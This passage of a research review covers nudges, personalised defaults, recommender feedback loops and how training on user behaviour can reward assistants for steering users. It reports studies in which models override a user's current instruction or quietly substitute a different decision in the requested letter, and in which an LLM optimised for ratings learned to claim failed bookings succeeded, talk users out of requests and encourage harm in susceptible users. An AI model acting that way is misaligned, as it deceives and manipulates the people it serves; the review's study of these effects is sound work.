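| Structure nudges, corrected, Maier and colleagues | 0.12 | 45% |
| Structure nudges, corrected, most precise estimates only, Maier and colleagues | 0.23 | 50% |
| Government trials without defaults, DellaVigna and Linos | 1.4 points | 41% |

The thirty-point effect of a prepared order, invented earlier to illustrate the mathematics, matches the estimate for defaults, but the table shows how much depends on whether that estimate is inflated. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign that it was. One of their tests even suggested that studies with larger effects were missing, and filling them in raised the average to 0.80. However, they warn that another of their tests is unreliable when results vary this much. The corrected range for structure nudges, from zero to 0.43, is too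 wide to settle the question. Defaults probably have a substantial effect on average, but a particular default may not move people by 27 points.

Some of the variation may depend on what has to happen after the choice. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, proposes sorting behaviours by whether they continue without further effort once chosen. Membership of a pension plan does, but saving enough over a whole career may not. The review does not test whether this explains why some nudges work. If it does, an assistant should find it much easier to cause a curry order than a gym visit, because it can complete the order itself but can only book the gym.

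### Why a small average effect is little comfort

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) reanalysed the data of Mertens and colleagues and objected to how the sceptics presented their results. The sceptics' models put the average effect near zero but also implied that true effects varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in one model and 0.5 in the other. Both models assume that effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. Because about 91% of the observed effects were positive, the models imply that many negative results were never published. It is also possible that few nudges backfire, most do very little and some do a lot, and the data can't show which explanation is right.

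Replication Index then calculated the average effect among nudges that work in the intended direction, and got 0.26 from one model and 0.44 from the other. The calculation could give a figure in this range even if nudges were as likely to backfire as to work. For example, the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 averages 0.40.

For an assistant, the variation in a nudge's effect matters more than the average, because an assistant can choose whom to nudge and how. Suppose a prepared order raises the order rate by 20 percentage points for half of users and lowers it by 20 for the rest, so that its average effect is zero. An assistant that learns which users order more in response, and prepares orders only for them, raises their order rate by the full 20 points. Conventional trials rarely measure the effect of such targeting, since they usually give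 everyone in a group the same nudge.

In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the term *hypernudge* for a nudge that is personalised and continually updated, using data about the person's behaviour and what the system has learned from everyone else. The default on a retirement form, by contrast, is the same for every new employee until somebody redesigns the form. Navigation apps are a familiar example of a hypernudge. If a driver ignores the suggested turn, the app recommends a new route from where she is. She can still go wherever she likes, but the app keeps recommending routes.

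### Defaults chosen because the user will accept them

An employer makes the pension plan the default because somebody thinks most employees would be better off in it. That choice can be paternalistic, but people can check and dispute the reason for it. An assistant that acts on intent forecasts makes curry the default because it expects the user to accept curry. Its only reason is the prediction, and the default helps to make the prediction come true.

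A personalised default doesn't have to be the option a person is predicted to choose. In 2013, Eric Johnson and colleagues ran six experiments in which people looked for the most cost-effective health insurance policy on websites modelled on American insurance exchanges. Without help, participants did little better than chance, partly because they gave too much weight to deductibles and other out-of-pocket costs. Calculation aids and a "smart" default improved their choices markedly. An assistant that forecast each person's choice could have learned the same bias and preselected the policies people were mistakenly drawn to, and people might have accepted those defaults at a very high rate.

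Forecasting is useful when the assistant correctly identifies a settled intent. The default then saves effort and changes little, as in the group of would-be organ donors whose default matched what most people chose anyway.

### When an old forecast overrides a new decision

An assistant can keep acting on what a user used to want after she has changed her mind. Yang (2026) studied this problem in *When History Overrides Intent* and called it *relational schema lock-in*. It occurs when an assistant lets what it has learned about a user from earlier conversations override her current instruction without her permission.

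Yang first collected 118 public reports of seemingly related problems with AI assistants and companions. In one, a user asked for another image prompt and called it a final attempt. The assistant listed the day's earlier "final" attempts, described the requests as procrastination and refused. Such reports can't show how common the problem is, because people post about the cases that annoy them.

In the second study, six language models each spent ten rounds talking with a simulated executive about the executive's decision, four months earlier, to remove a senior employee called Alex. The executive stood by the decision, wavered, or came to regret it. The executive then reversed course without explanation, asking for an announcement that closed off Alex's return after the regretful conversation, and for an email offering Alex the job back after the other two.

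GPT-5.5 wrote the requested text in all 45 runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in only 4 and usually asked the executive to explain or reconsider first. When Yang made the same requests without any prior conversation, the five models tested complied all 130 times, so the earlier conversation caused the resistance. That resistance isn't always a fault, since a human colleague who had just heard ten rounds of argument against rehiring Alex might also ask what had changed.

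Unannounced changes are harder to defend. Of the 197 texts the models delivered, 71 contained changes the executive hadn't requested, often apologies or conciliatory phrases. In another scenario, a founder talked through a planned stock-market listing, decided to keep the company private, and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses provided that email. In 45 the model withheld it, and in 36 it wrote one that paused or delayed the listing instead. Yang calls this last outcome *artifact substitution*, because the user gets the kind of document she asked for with a different decision in it.

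The third study tested how people respond. In it, 360 participants each managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup, chose their best reasons for supporting it, and wrote a letter with an AI assistant to attract other investors. The lead investor later pulled out $6,000. All the participants then chose to withdraw completely, signed a statement explaining why, and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter.

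Yang scripted all the assistant's replies and randomly assigned participants to one of six conditions. In one, the assistant wrote the cancellation letter. In another, it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without mentioning the difference. In three more, it questioned or resisted the decision before writing anything, and in the last, it asked whether the participant wanted its opinion first. Participants could send a letter, ask for changes or choose not to send it. Yang recorded whether they sent a letter, whether that letter cancelled the investment, and what they said they wanted afterwards.

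| The assistant's response | Sent any letter | Sent a cancellation | Afterwards preferred suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation | 88.3% | 88.3% | 43.3% |
| Substituted a suspension | 86.7% | 11.7% | 70.0% |
| Questioned the decision, citing the participant's own reasons | 46.8% | 46.8% | 64.5% |
| Questioned it without citing them | 55.0% | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Openly resisted | 59.6% | 59.6% | 59.6% |
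| Asked before giving an opinion | 60.7% | 60.7% | 57.4% |

Three quarters of the people who asked for a cancellation letter but received a suspension letter sent it. They rated their assistant as no more inclined to question their decision than did people whose assistant had obeyed. The suspension letter worked much like a prepared action, since it was ready to send and correcting it took an extra step. Participants who objected to its substance got a cancellation letter, but those who asked only for a change of tone got the suspension again in different words. The experiment doesn't show whether people overlooked the change or noticed and accepted it.

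Yang draws attention to 11 people who sent the suspension letter but afterwards said they wanted to cancel. Results from the group with the obedient assistant make it harder to treat these cases as evidence of an assistant acting against a user's intent. In that group, 53 of 60 people sent a cancellation, and 26 of the 60 then said they preferred suspension. So at least 19 people sent a cancellation but said they preferred suspension, although nobody had altered their letter. Many participants evidently had no settled intent, which isn't surprising when the money was imaginary.

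The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more convincing. Substitution raised the share who ended up preferring suspension from 43% to 70%, so the letter seems to have changed what some people wanted as well as what they sent. Yang excluded 125 participants because of a fault on the recruitment platform, but including them barely changes the main result. A larger limitation is that the study used a single scenario with a scripted assistant, and the conflict arose within one session. No one has yet tested whether assistants with months of stored memories behave this way.

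A developer who counted only sent letters would have seen almost no difference between the assistant that obeyed and the one that substituted its own letter. If the assistant kept a record, it would also add the suspension letter to the user's history as evidence that she had wanted to stay invested all along.

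## Feedback loops in recommender systems

An assistant that learns from user history it has influenced has the same problem as a recommender system, the software that decides which videos, songs or products to show each visitor to a site. For decades, companies have retrained recommender systems on people's responses to earlier recommendations, so researchers have studied this loop far more in recommender systems than in assistants.

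Suppose a food-delivery app puts one restaurant at the top of a user's screen each evening. She likes curry and Thai food equally, and orders whichever is shown 30% of the time. The app starts with a weak prediction that she prefers curry, so over 100 evenings it shows her curry 90 times and Thai food 10 times. She orders 27 curries and 3 Thai meals. A model trained on those orders will predict that she likes curry nine times as much as Thai food. After retraining, the app shows her curry every evening, and over the next 100 evenings she orders 30 curries and no Thai food. Her orders now match the forecast, and the app no longer collects data that could correct it.

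This loop has three effects that are easy to confuse. After the first 100 evenings, the log gives a skewed picture of the user's taste, which hasn't changed. A developer who had also recorded what the app displayed could correct this, since she ordered from each restaurant 30% of the time it was shown. In the second 100 evenings, her behaviour narrows to a less varied diet than she would have chosen with both restaurants in view, though her taste may still be the same. But if a year of curry leaves her liking it more and Thai food less, the app has produced an *induced preference shift*, a change in a user's preferences caused by a system's own outputs. If the app then went back to showing both restaurants equally often, she would soon order from both again unless her taste had changed.

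Skewed data can also make different people look alike. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) describes a simple film recommender that wrongly infers from its own recommendations that two users share a taste. It then recommends the same films to both, which makes their histories more alike. A recommender that picks films at random doesn't do this.

### Narrower behaviour with fixed tastes

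Users' behaviour can narrow without any change in their tastes, as Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) found in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. They simulated 100 users with fixed tastes, each of whom chose one item per round for 100 rounds. Users weighed how good an item looked to them against its position in the recommended list. Under the paper's formula, a user would choose the tenth item over the first only if it looked more than six times as good.

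The simulation compared four common kinds of recommender with a random one and an ideal one that knew what each user would enjoy. The four were based on popularity, item features, friends' choices and patterns across users, respectively. The researchers paired each user with the most similar other user and measured how much their choices overlapped. People with similar tastes should choose some of the same things, so only overlap beyond what the ideal recommender produced counted as a problem.

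The extra overlap in users' choices was small and soon disappeared when the developer trained a model only once, but it kept growing when the developer retrained the model every round, with no matching gain in how much users enjoyed what they chose. Users who did worst relative to ideal recommendations also tended to have become most like their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with unusual tastes may lose most, because a simple model describes them badly. The comparison is imperfect because the retrained models began recommending after 10 rounds and the others after 50, so users also spent longer with the retrained models.

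The loop also affects testing, because new models score better on a recommender's logs if they resemble that recommender. For example, the film site MovieLens recommends films using patterns across users. Researchers often test new algorithms on its public data, where algorithms of the same type will probably do well. A developer who tests a new assistant on logs from the old one could likewise overrate it because it resembles the old one.

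### Models in which interest drifts

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues instead assume that each response changes the user's interest. They distinguish two terms that people often use interchangeably. A *filter bubble* is the narrow selection a system shows someone, and an *echo chamber* is the effect of repeated exposure on that person's interest.

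In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, a user's interest in an item is a number, and a higher number makes a click more likely. At zero she clicks half the time. For items that reinforce themselves, a click raises her interest a little and ignoring the item lowers it. Her interest therefore tends to rise when it is above zero, which makes the next click more likely, and to fall when it is below zero. Jiang and colleagues prove that if the average change stays above some minimum size as interest becomes more extreme, and each single change is limited in size, then interest in an item that the system keeps showing will grow or fall without limit, so she ends up nearly always clicking on it or nearly always ignoring it.

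That conclusion is close to what the theorem assumes. The theorem doesn't apply to someone whose interest corrects itself, such as a person who tires of curry after three weeks of it. A second theorem needs much weaker assumptions, but it shows only that interest will eventually pass any given level at least once, which is also true of a random walk.

When recommenders showed five items at a time from a set of 100, all but a random one soon concentrated on the five items that reinforced themselves most. A recommender that had perfect information about the user's current interests, and always showed her favourites, changed those interests faster than two standard algorithms that had to learn by trial. The recommender that changed them fastest ignored her current interests and picked the items whose appeal would grow quickest, which also earned the most clicks in the long run. So if the predicted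 items change the user's interests, better prediction can make the drift worse. A little random variation also sped up the drift, because the recommender came across items that reinforced themselves more strongly. Only larger amounts slowed it down.

Drift stopped for some recommenders when new items kept arriving, so no single item had to be shown indefinitely. A steady supply of new items is feasible for news or videos, but harder for restaurant delivery, where only a handful of restaurants may serve a given address.

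It takes experiments on people to show whether real tastes drift, because one simulation assumes that tastes stay fixed and the other assumes that they change.

### Predicted ratings that moved people's own ratings

Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, tested whether a predicted rating affects how people rate something they have just seen. The detailed figures come from the team's earlier workshop report, in the *DecisionsRecSys11 Proceedings*.

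In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it out of five. The researchers showed some of them a made-up prediction, attributed to a recommender system, that they would give it either 1.5 or 4.5 stars. When the prediction came before the episode, people who saw the low number gave an average of 2.78 and people who saw the high number gave 3.48, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations. Those who saw no prediction gave an average of 3.22.

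Whether people saw the number before the episode or just afterwards made no detectable difference. A number shown afterwards can't have changed the experience of watching, so the number probably influenced people while they were deciding on a rating. Psychologists call this *anchoring*, the tendency to start from a number one has just seen and adjust too little.

Trust seems to matter too. When the message described the recommender as an early test version, the averages were 2.83 and 3.08, a difference small enough to be chance. The workshop report gives this effect as 0.16 standard deviations, though the averages it reports imply about 0.27, and it doesn't directly test whether the effect was smaller than in the other groups.

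The second experiment used real predictions, based on each person's ratings of other shows. The researchers displayed some predictions unaltered and raised or lowered others by 1.5 stars. On average, the 197 participants rated their show 0.40 stars above the real prediction if they had seen a raised number and 0.12 below it if they had seen a lowered one. The difference was 0.53 standard deviations.

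Showing people the unaltered prediction didn't change their average ratings or make the prediction look more accurate. The averages and spreads in the report imply a typical error of about 0.97 stars when people saw the real prediction and 0.95 when they saw none. With around 50 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest improvement, but the unaltered predictions had little self-fulfilling effect.

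In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes alongside predictions that the researchers had altered by various amounts. Each point of alteration moved ratings by 0.35 points on average, though people varied widely and at least one tended to move the other way. An effect of this size should die out in a simple loop where the recommender uses each rating as its next prediction. A prediction one point too high would lead to a rating 0.35 points too high, and the next rating would be about 0.12 points too high. The retraining theorem covers this case because ratings move less than the predictions do.

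These results are good evidence that a visible forecast can skew the data a system learns from, but weaker evidence that it changes people's taste, because a rating given moments after seeing a number may not affect what someone watches next week. ERIM's *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*, the summary of a talk on later studies, reports that recommendations also changed how much people were willing to pay, which is harder to explain as careless use of a rating scale. Correcting the ratings afterwards works badly, according to *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014), probably because anchoring varies so much from person to person and from item to item.

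### How strong filter bubbles are in practice

Most research on real feeds concerns politics, where the fear is that recommenders make people's views more extreme by showing them ever more of what they already agree with. Earlier results conflict. Jiang and colleagues cite a MovieLens study in which both the recommended films and the films people engaged with became less varied over time, but also several studies of online news that found evidence against echo chambers. They also cite a study that found that people's own choices on Facebook limited what they saw more than the algorithm did.

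*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) used data on every active adult Facebook user in the United States. In 2020, the median user got 50.4% of what they saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7% from those with the opposite leaning. About a fifth of users got more than three quarters of what they saw from like-minded sources. But political content and news each made up only about 7% of what the median user saw.

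Nyhan and colleagues then altered the feeds of some of their 23,377 volunteers for three months around the presidential election. This cut like-minded sources' share of the content people saw from 53.7% to 36.2%. People responded to less of this content in total because they saw less of it, but they were more likely to respond to each item they saw. None of the eight main measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. Some of the team worked for Meta, which owns Facebook, but the lead academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta couldn't block publication.

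For ethical reasons, the Facebook experiment only reduced like-minded content. Increasing it might have had a larger effect. Most participants had also used Facebook for years, so changing their feeds for three months can't show how the earlier years affected them.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 8,883 people on a site they built to look like YouTube. In three of the experiments, participants started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose from four recommendations at a time, watching up to five videos in all. Some participants got more one-sided recommendations, with three of the four taking the same side as the video they had just watched. The others got two recommendations from each side.

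The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Compared with balanced recommendations, they raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. Attitudes hardly changed. The few detectable shifts all came from one of the three experiments and were at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, and they did detect small effects of the first video on people with moderate views. In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed sequence of videos, and it made no detectable difference whether the videos became more extreme or stayed at the same level.

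Liu and colleagues studied sessions of 15 to 30 minutes, so they can't rule out effects that build up over months, or large effects on a few susceptible people. Some of the earlier experiments they review found that one-sided content polarized people, others found no such effect, and one suggested that shielding people from opposing views might help by avoiding a backlash.

Hosseinmardi et al. (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used automated accounts to test the recommender. They concluded that since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, what people watch has mostly reflected their own preferences, and that any influence from recommendations has been moderating. When an account with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations stopped reflecting that history within about 30 videos, though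 the homepage took longer. A feedback loop is less worrying when new behaviour can undo it this quickly.

Evidence that ranking algorithms change how people feel about their political opponents is mixed. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that people felt worse about their opponents after reading tweets chosen by an algorithm that favours engagement than after reading tweets in reverse chronological order, but the researchers asked immediately after each tweet. The same paper describes a 2023 experiment on Facebook's and Instagram's ranking algorithms, which found no significant change in hostility between political groups over periods of up to three months. The paper points out that such an experiment misses the indirect effect a ranking algorithm has when it changes what people write to get noticed, and so what everyone reads.

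### How behaviour can change when attitudes don't

When three of the four videos on offer take one side, people will watch more of that side even if they choose at random, which partly explains the change in viewing. Liu and colleagues calculate that random choice would have shifted the share by about 12 points, at least as much as they observed for either group, so viewing could have changed without any change in preference. This resembles the new-tab experiment, where icons for familiar sites reduced visits to other sites within a single session.

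Nyhan and colleagues point out that people also get information from friends, television and many other sources, so even a big change on Facebook may only slightly change the information that shapes their attitudes. Persuasion is difficult too, particularly during a bitterly contested election. Five videos are unlikely to change the mind of someone who has argued about gun control for twenty years, and when persuasion does work, its effects often fade.

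These results are reassuring about political beliefs, but less so about intent forecasts. A forecast that someone will order a curry can come true without any change in her general opinion of curry. What she wants for dinner is also probably much less settled than her view on gun control, and so more like a first opinion of a sitcom, which a number on a screen did change. A developer who found that an assistant hadn't changed its users' values would still not know whether it had changed their everyday choices.

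### What carries over to assistants

Recommenders learn from large numbers of people, and many use some people's choices to make recommendations to others. An assistant that relies on its notes about one user should do this less, but that may not be enough to keep users from becoming too alike. In the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, users also became too alike with a recommender that matched the features of items to each user's own profile. An assistant also has less data, so one Friday when it prompted a user to order makes up a larger part of what it knows about that user. Assistants built on the same model may also push many users towards similar choices if the model tends to suggest the same things to everyone.

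An assistant's options are also open-ended. A recommender chooses from a catalogue, so its developer can record which items it displayed and how likely each one was to appear. Chaney and colleagues advise developers to log information about the recommender along with people's behaviour. In a preliminary test, they found that weighting the data to account for the recommender's influence could make simulated users better off and less alike. Weighting the data this way is much harder for an assistant that writes a new message each time, because nobody has a list of the other messages it might have written.

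The biggest difference between a recommender and an assistant is probably that an assistant can act on its forecasts. A recommender usually controls only what people see, and they still have to click on a post or order a meal themselves. When an assistant places the order itself, the loop no longer depends on how persuasive the forecast was.

Users have an advantage with an assistant because they can tell it what they want. A video site has to guess from a skipped video whether a user was bored, busy or annoyed, but she can tell an assistant that she is trying to cook more and wants no more takeaway suggestions. The assistant then has a goal to serve that clicks alone rarely reveal and that may conflict with her habits. However, she can object only to what she notices.

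*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) raises a further difficulty with relying on what users say. It draws on *reinforcing spirals*, a theory from media research which holds that people choose media that suit their interests, the media change those interests, and the changed interests influence what people choose next. Other experiences can weaken the process, so it doesn't always escalate. The paper points out that, similarly, a user's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's previous replies.

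Ignoring accepted suggestions and training only on unprompted requests may not break the feedback loop, because the assistant's earlier suggestions can shape those requests too. A developer might still choose this approach because unprompted requests look like the best available evidence of a user's unaided intent. But after three months of Friday notifications suggesting curry, a user may open the app and type "the usual curry, please" before any notification arrives. The log will record an unprompted request, although she might never have had a usual curry without the assistant. Even a goal the user states may have been first proposed by the assistant in an earlier conversation.

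Li and colleagues also suggest that an assistant may connect observation, adaptation and influence more closely than a feed does, which they call *feedback-loop tightening*. A feed mostly reorders existing posts, while an assistant can write a new answer to the user's latest objection. It can learn from her explanation of why she didn't want a suggestion, remember this in later sessions, and use what it learned about her work when she asks about shopping. The same abilities make an assistant useful, and they could loosen the loop if it uses her explanation to stop making the suggestion. Li and colleagues present feedback-loop tightening as a hypothesis and provide no new data to test it.

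Two longer experiments had different results. In one, participants talked for three weeks with an AI that tended to agree with them, which affected how they sought advice and how satisfied they were with real social interactions. In the other, which lasted four weeks, the assigned type of chatbot and conversation had no significant effect on the measured outcomes. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did have worse outcomes, but researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so the heavier use may have been a result of their difficulties. Both experiments studied conversation, so they don't show what happens when an assistant also fills shopping baskets and places orders.

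## When training rewards an assistant for steering its user

In most of the feedback loops described so far, a system changed people's behaviour as a side effect and then learned from the result. Training can also reward an assistant for changing its user's behaviour. The strength of that incentive depends on whether the assistant's output can affect the data used to score it, and on how the developer uses the score.

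### From fixed logs to direct rewards

Suppose the developer of the takeaway assistant trains the forecaster on a year of orders from before the assistant existed. The forecasts can't change those orders, so training can't reward steering. The same was true when LongNAP learned by reinforcement from old recordings. A forecaster trained on fixed logs may still influence people once its forecasts trigger notifications, but training didn't reward it for doing so.

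The incentive is stronger when the developer keeps retraining on logs that the assistant has influenced. This can produce steering only if forecasts affect what users do and the developer treats the resulting behaviour as the right answer in the next round. The assistant can then drift into a self-fulfilling forecast, as it did when a first guess of 55% settled at 70%. This drift doesn't consistently go in one direction, since a first guess of 45% settled at the user's unaided rate. But if the developer deploys several versions and keeps the one with the best score, a version that makes its users more predictable has an advantage. Selection can then favour steering even if no single version learned to steer.

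Reinforcement learning on users' later behaviour directly rewards steering. The assistant acts, the user responds, and the algorithm makes actions that led to a good response more likely. If preparing a curry makes the user more likely to accept an order, the assistant will learn to prepare curries, even if the user only wants curry because the assistant started making it. The assistant only has to try enough different actions to find one that works, and the effect has to appear before the developer stops counting the reward.

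A short calculation shows how a change of algorithm can introduce the incentive while the goal stays the same. Take the earlier user whose unaided rate is 60% and whose rate under a forecast of $p$ is $r = 0.42 + 0.3p$. The expected Brier score (lower is better) is again $(p-r)^2 + r(1-r)$. Ordinary training observes what she did and adjusts the forecast to fit. It treats $r$ as fixed, so the slope of the score is $2(p-r)$. That is zero at 60%, and the forecast stays there. An algorithm that instead measures how the score responds to the forecast will also pick up the change in $r$. The slope is then

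$$1.4(p-r) + 0.3(1-2r),$$

which is −0.06 at 60%. A higher forecast now improves the score, and the algorithm keeps raising it until it reaches 67.5%, the biased forecast that minimizes performative risk.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) draw this distinction for AI forecasters in general in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. Gradient updates on observed outcomes lead to accurate forecasts under suitable conditions, whereas policy gradients, a standard reinforcement learning method, optimize the score including the forecast's influence on the outcome. A developer could describe either method as training the model to predict accurately.

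### Why predictable users improve an accuracy score

People usually score forecasts with a *proper scoring rule*, which gives forecasters the best expected score when they report their true beliefs. The theory behind these rules assumes that forecasts don't affect outcomes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 paper that states this assumption.

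One proper rule is the quadratic score, a rescaled Brier score on which higher is better. If a forecaster gives probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ and outcome $i$ happens, the score is

$$2p_i - \sum_j p_j^2.$$

When the forecast is exactly right, the expected score is the sum of the squared probabilities. It is 0.50 for an event with a 50% chance and 0.82 for one with a 90% chance.

Suppose a user has a 40% chance of choosing curry for dinner, 30% pasta, 20% Thai food and 10% leftovers. An assistant that forecasts these probabilities exactly has an expected score of 0.30. If it prepares a curry order and this changes the probabilities to 85% for curry and 5% for each alternative, an exact forecast has an expected score of 0.73. The forecast is no more accurate than before, but its expected score has more than doubled because the user's choice has become more predictable.

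Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when several forecasts would each be accurate if announced, the lowest or the highest always scores best. In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate. The table uses the quadratic score and their formula for how readers respond.

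| Forecast of a bank run | Actual chance after the forecast | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.89 |

An AI that maximized this score would announce that a run was certain. That forecast would be five percentage points too high, and it would probably destroy a bank that would probably have survived an honest forecast of 10%.

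Oesterheld and colleagues show that this inaccuracy can arise with any strictly proper scoring rule. For each rule, there are situations in which only one forecast is accurate and a different one scores better. If people's responses vary smoothly and follow no special pattern, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, unless it gives some outcome zero probability. With the quadratic score and two outcomes, the error is at most the strength of people's response times the forecast's distance from 50%. For the user above, that limit is 0.3 times 17.5 percentage points, or 5.25 points, which is exactly how far the forecast of 67.5% is from her resulting rate.

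For yes-or-no forecasts, a developer who knows an upper limit on the forecast's influence can choose a proper scoring rule that keeps the error as small as she likes. But such a rule has to penalize the same mistake far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, and it still favours an extreme forecast when several are accurate. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate in a model of yes-or-no forecasts with audits. With three or more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. This limit applies to an assistant that forecasts what a user will have for dinner or write next, because both have many possible outcomes.

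These results describe a forecaster that correctly predicts how people will respond and chooses the best-scoring forecast. They don't show that a particular training method will produce such a forecaster.

### How selection brings out a hidden incentive

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested which training methods lead a learner to steer its users. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. They call an incentive *hidden* if steering would improve performance but the learner behaves as if it wouldn't.

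In their first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. However, if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next step and becomes trivial to predict. The learner can therefore make its later task easier only by making a larger error now. It fails the test if it does this, because the researchers wanted good predictions, not an easier problem.

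Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent passed the test. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, regularly compares them, and replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The measure of error stayed the same, but learners in large populations now often failed. Some learner will predict above 0.5 by chance, its later errors will shrink, and the outer loop will copy it. A large population makes such a learner more likely, and frequent comparisons give the loop more chances to copy it.

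In the second test, each learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. The researchers set the learners to count only the present reward, so the learners should always defect. Those without an outer loop always defected, but those with one often cooperated.

Q-learning, a common algorithm, sometimes failed this test even without an outer loop. It settled on cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a specially chosen starting point. Krueger and colleagues explain that a learner mostly repeats its last move, so when it cooperates, it has usually cooperated the time before as well. It then credits its current move with a benefit that came from the earlier one. An assistant that prepares curry every Friday could make a similar mistake by crediting this week's notification for a habit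 that earlier notifications built.

The researchers also simulated a news recommender with ten types of reader. Showing readers a topic always made them more interested in it, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. When an outer loop selected recommenders for accuracy, accuracy improved faster, but readers' interests also moved faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders more than 60% accurate, so tests on weak predictors may not reveal it. The experiment shows that selecting for accuracy can amplify existing drift, but it can't show how easily real readers' interests change, because the researchers built the drift into their simulated readers.

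Companies run outer loops of this kind whenever they test new models on users and keep those that do best. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, using conversations with earlier versions to train later ones. The stated goal was engagement. In week-long trials, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased it, with gains of up to 19.4% in engagement depth. The characters also became much better at following instructions, which may have given people more reason to talk to them. The rise in engagement alone doesn't show whether the characters became better or just harder to stop talking to.

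### Training on the ratings of simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when users' ratings are the reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. It talked with users simulated by other language models, which rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained it on the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones, and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

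They used four kinds of conversation:

- In *therapy-talk*, a user describes a temptation such as gambling or theft and hopes for encouragement.
- In *booking-assistance*, a user wants a flight, table or ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see.
- In *action-advice*, a user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking or skipping medication.
- In *political-questions*, a user hints at an opinion and asks what the model thinks.

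Harmful behaviour emerged in all four within a few rounds. The model learned to encourage the temptations and to agree with extreme political views, which is sycophancy towards wishes and opinions the users already had.

The advice conversations are closer to a self-fulfilling forecast, because the user hasn't decided yet. After the model replied, the simulation estimated how likely the user was to go ahead, then used that probability to draw at random whether they did. Users who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation higher. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and a much larger share of users made the harmful choice.

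In the booking conversations, users gave poor ratings when the model admitted that a booking had failed. Most often it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through, but it also learned to talk them out of booking, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" A user who gives up on the trip has no failed booking to complain about, because the model has steered them away from wanting something it couldn't deliver.

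The researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible, while the rest gave good ratings to good advice. A short profile described each user as independent or easily led. Even when just 2% were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to treat the others properly. In another version, half the users were susceptible and the profiles differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, and the model learned to use that difference too. When the opening messages gave no clue, the model had to infer who was susceptible during the conversation and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully towards 75% of susceptible users and 20% of the others.

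### Mitigations that backfired

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these examples made up three quarters of the data, they reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly. They did improve the model's results on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

They also had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This filtering helped in several cases. In the booking conversations, it stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the assistant then did more to talk users out of booking. The filter's instructions explained that users couldn't see the error and that hiding it was deceptive, yet the filter missed much of the subtler behaviour. A suggestion to reconsider a trip looks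 harmless on its own, and sometimes it is good advice.

### What simulated users can and can't show

The researchers acknowledge that parts of the simulation are unrealistic. The booking tool always failed, and risky choices reliably led to good experiences. Because the users were language models acting on prompts, the experiment shows that the training method will exploit weaknesses in ratings where they exist, but it doesn't show how common those weaknesses are in people. Training also used a score for every conversation, which is unrealistic because real users rarely rate anything.

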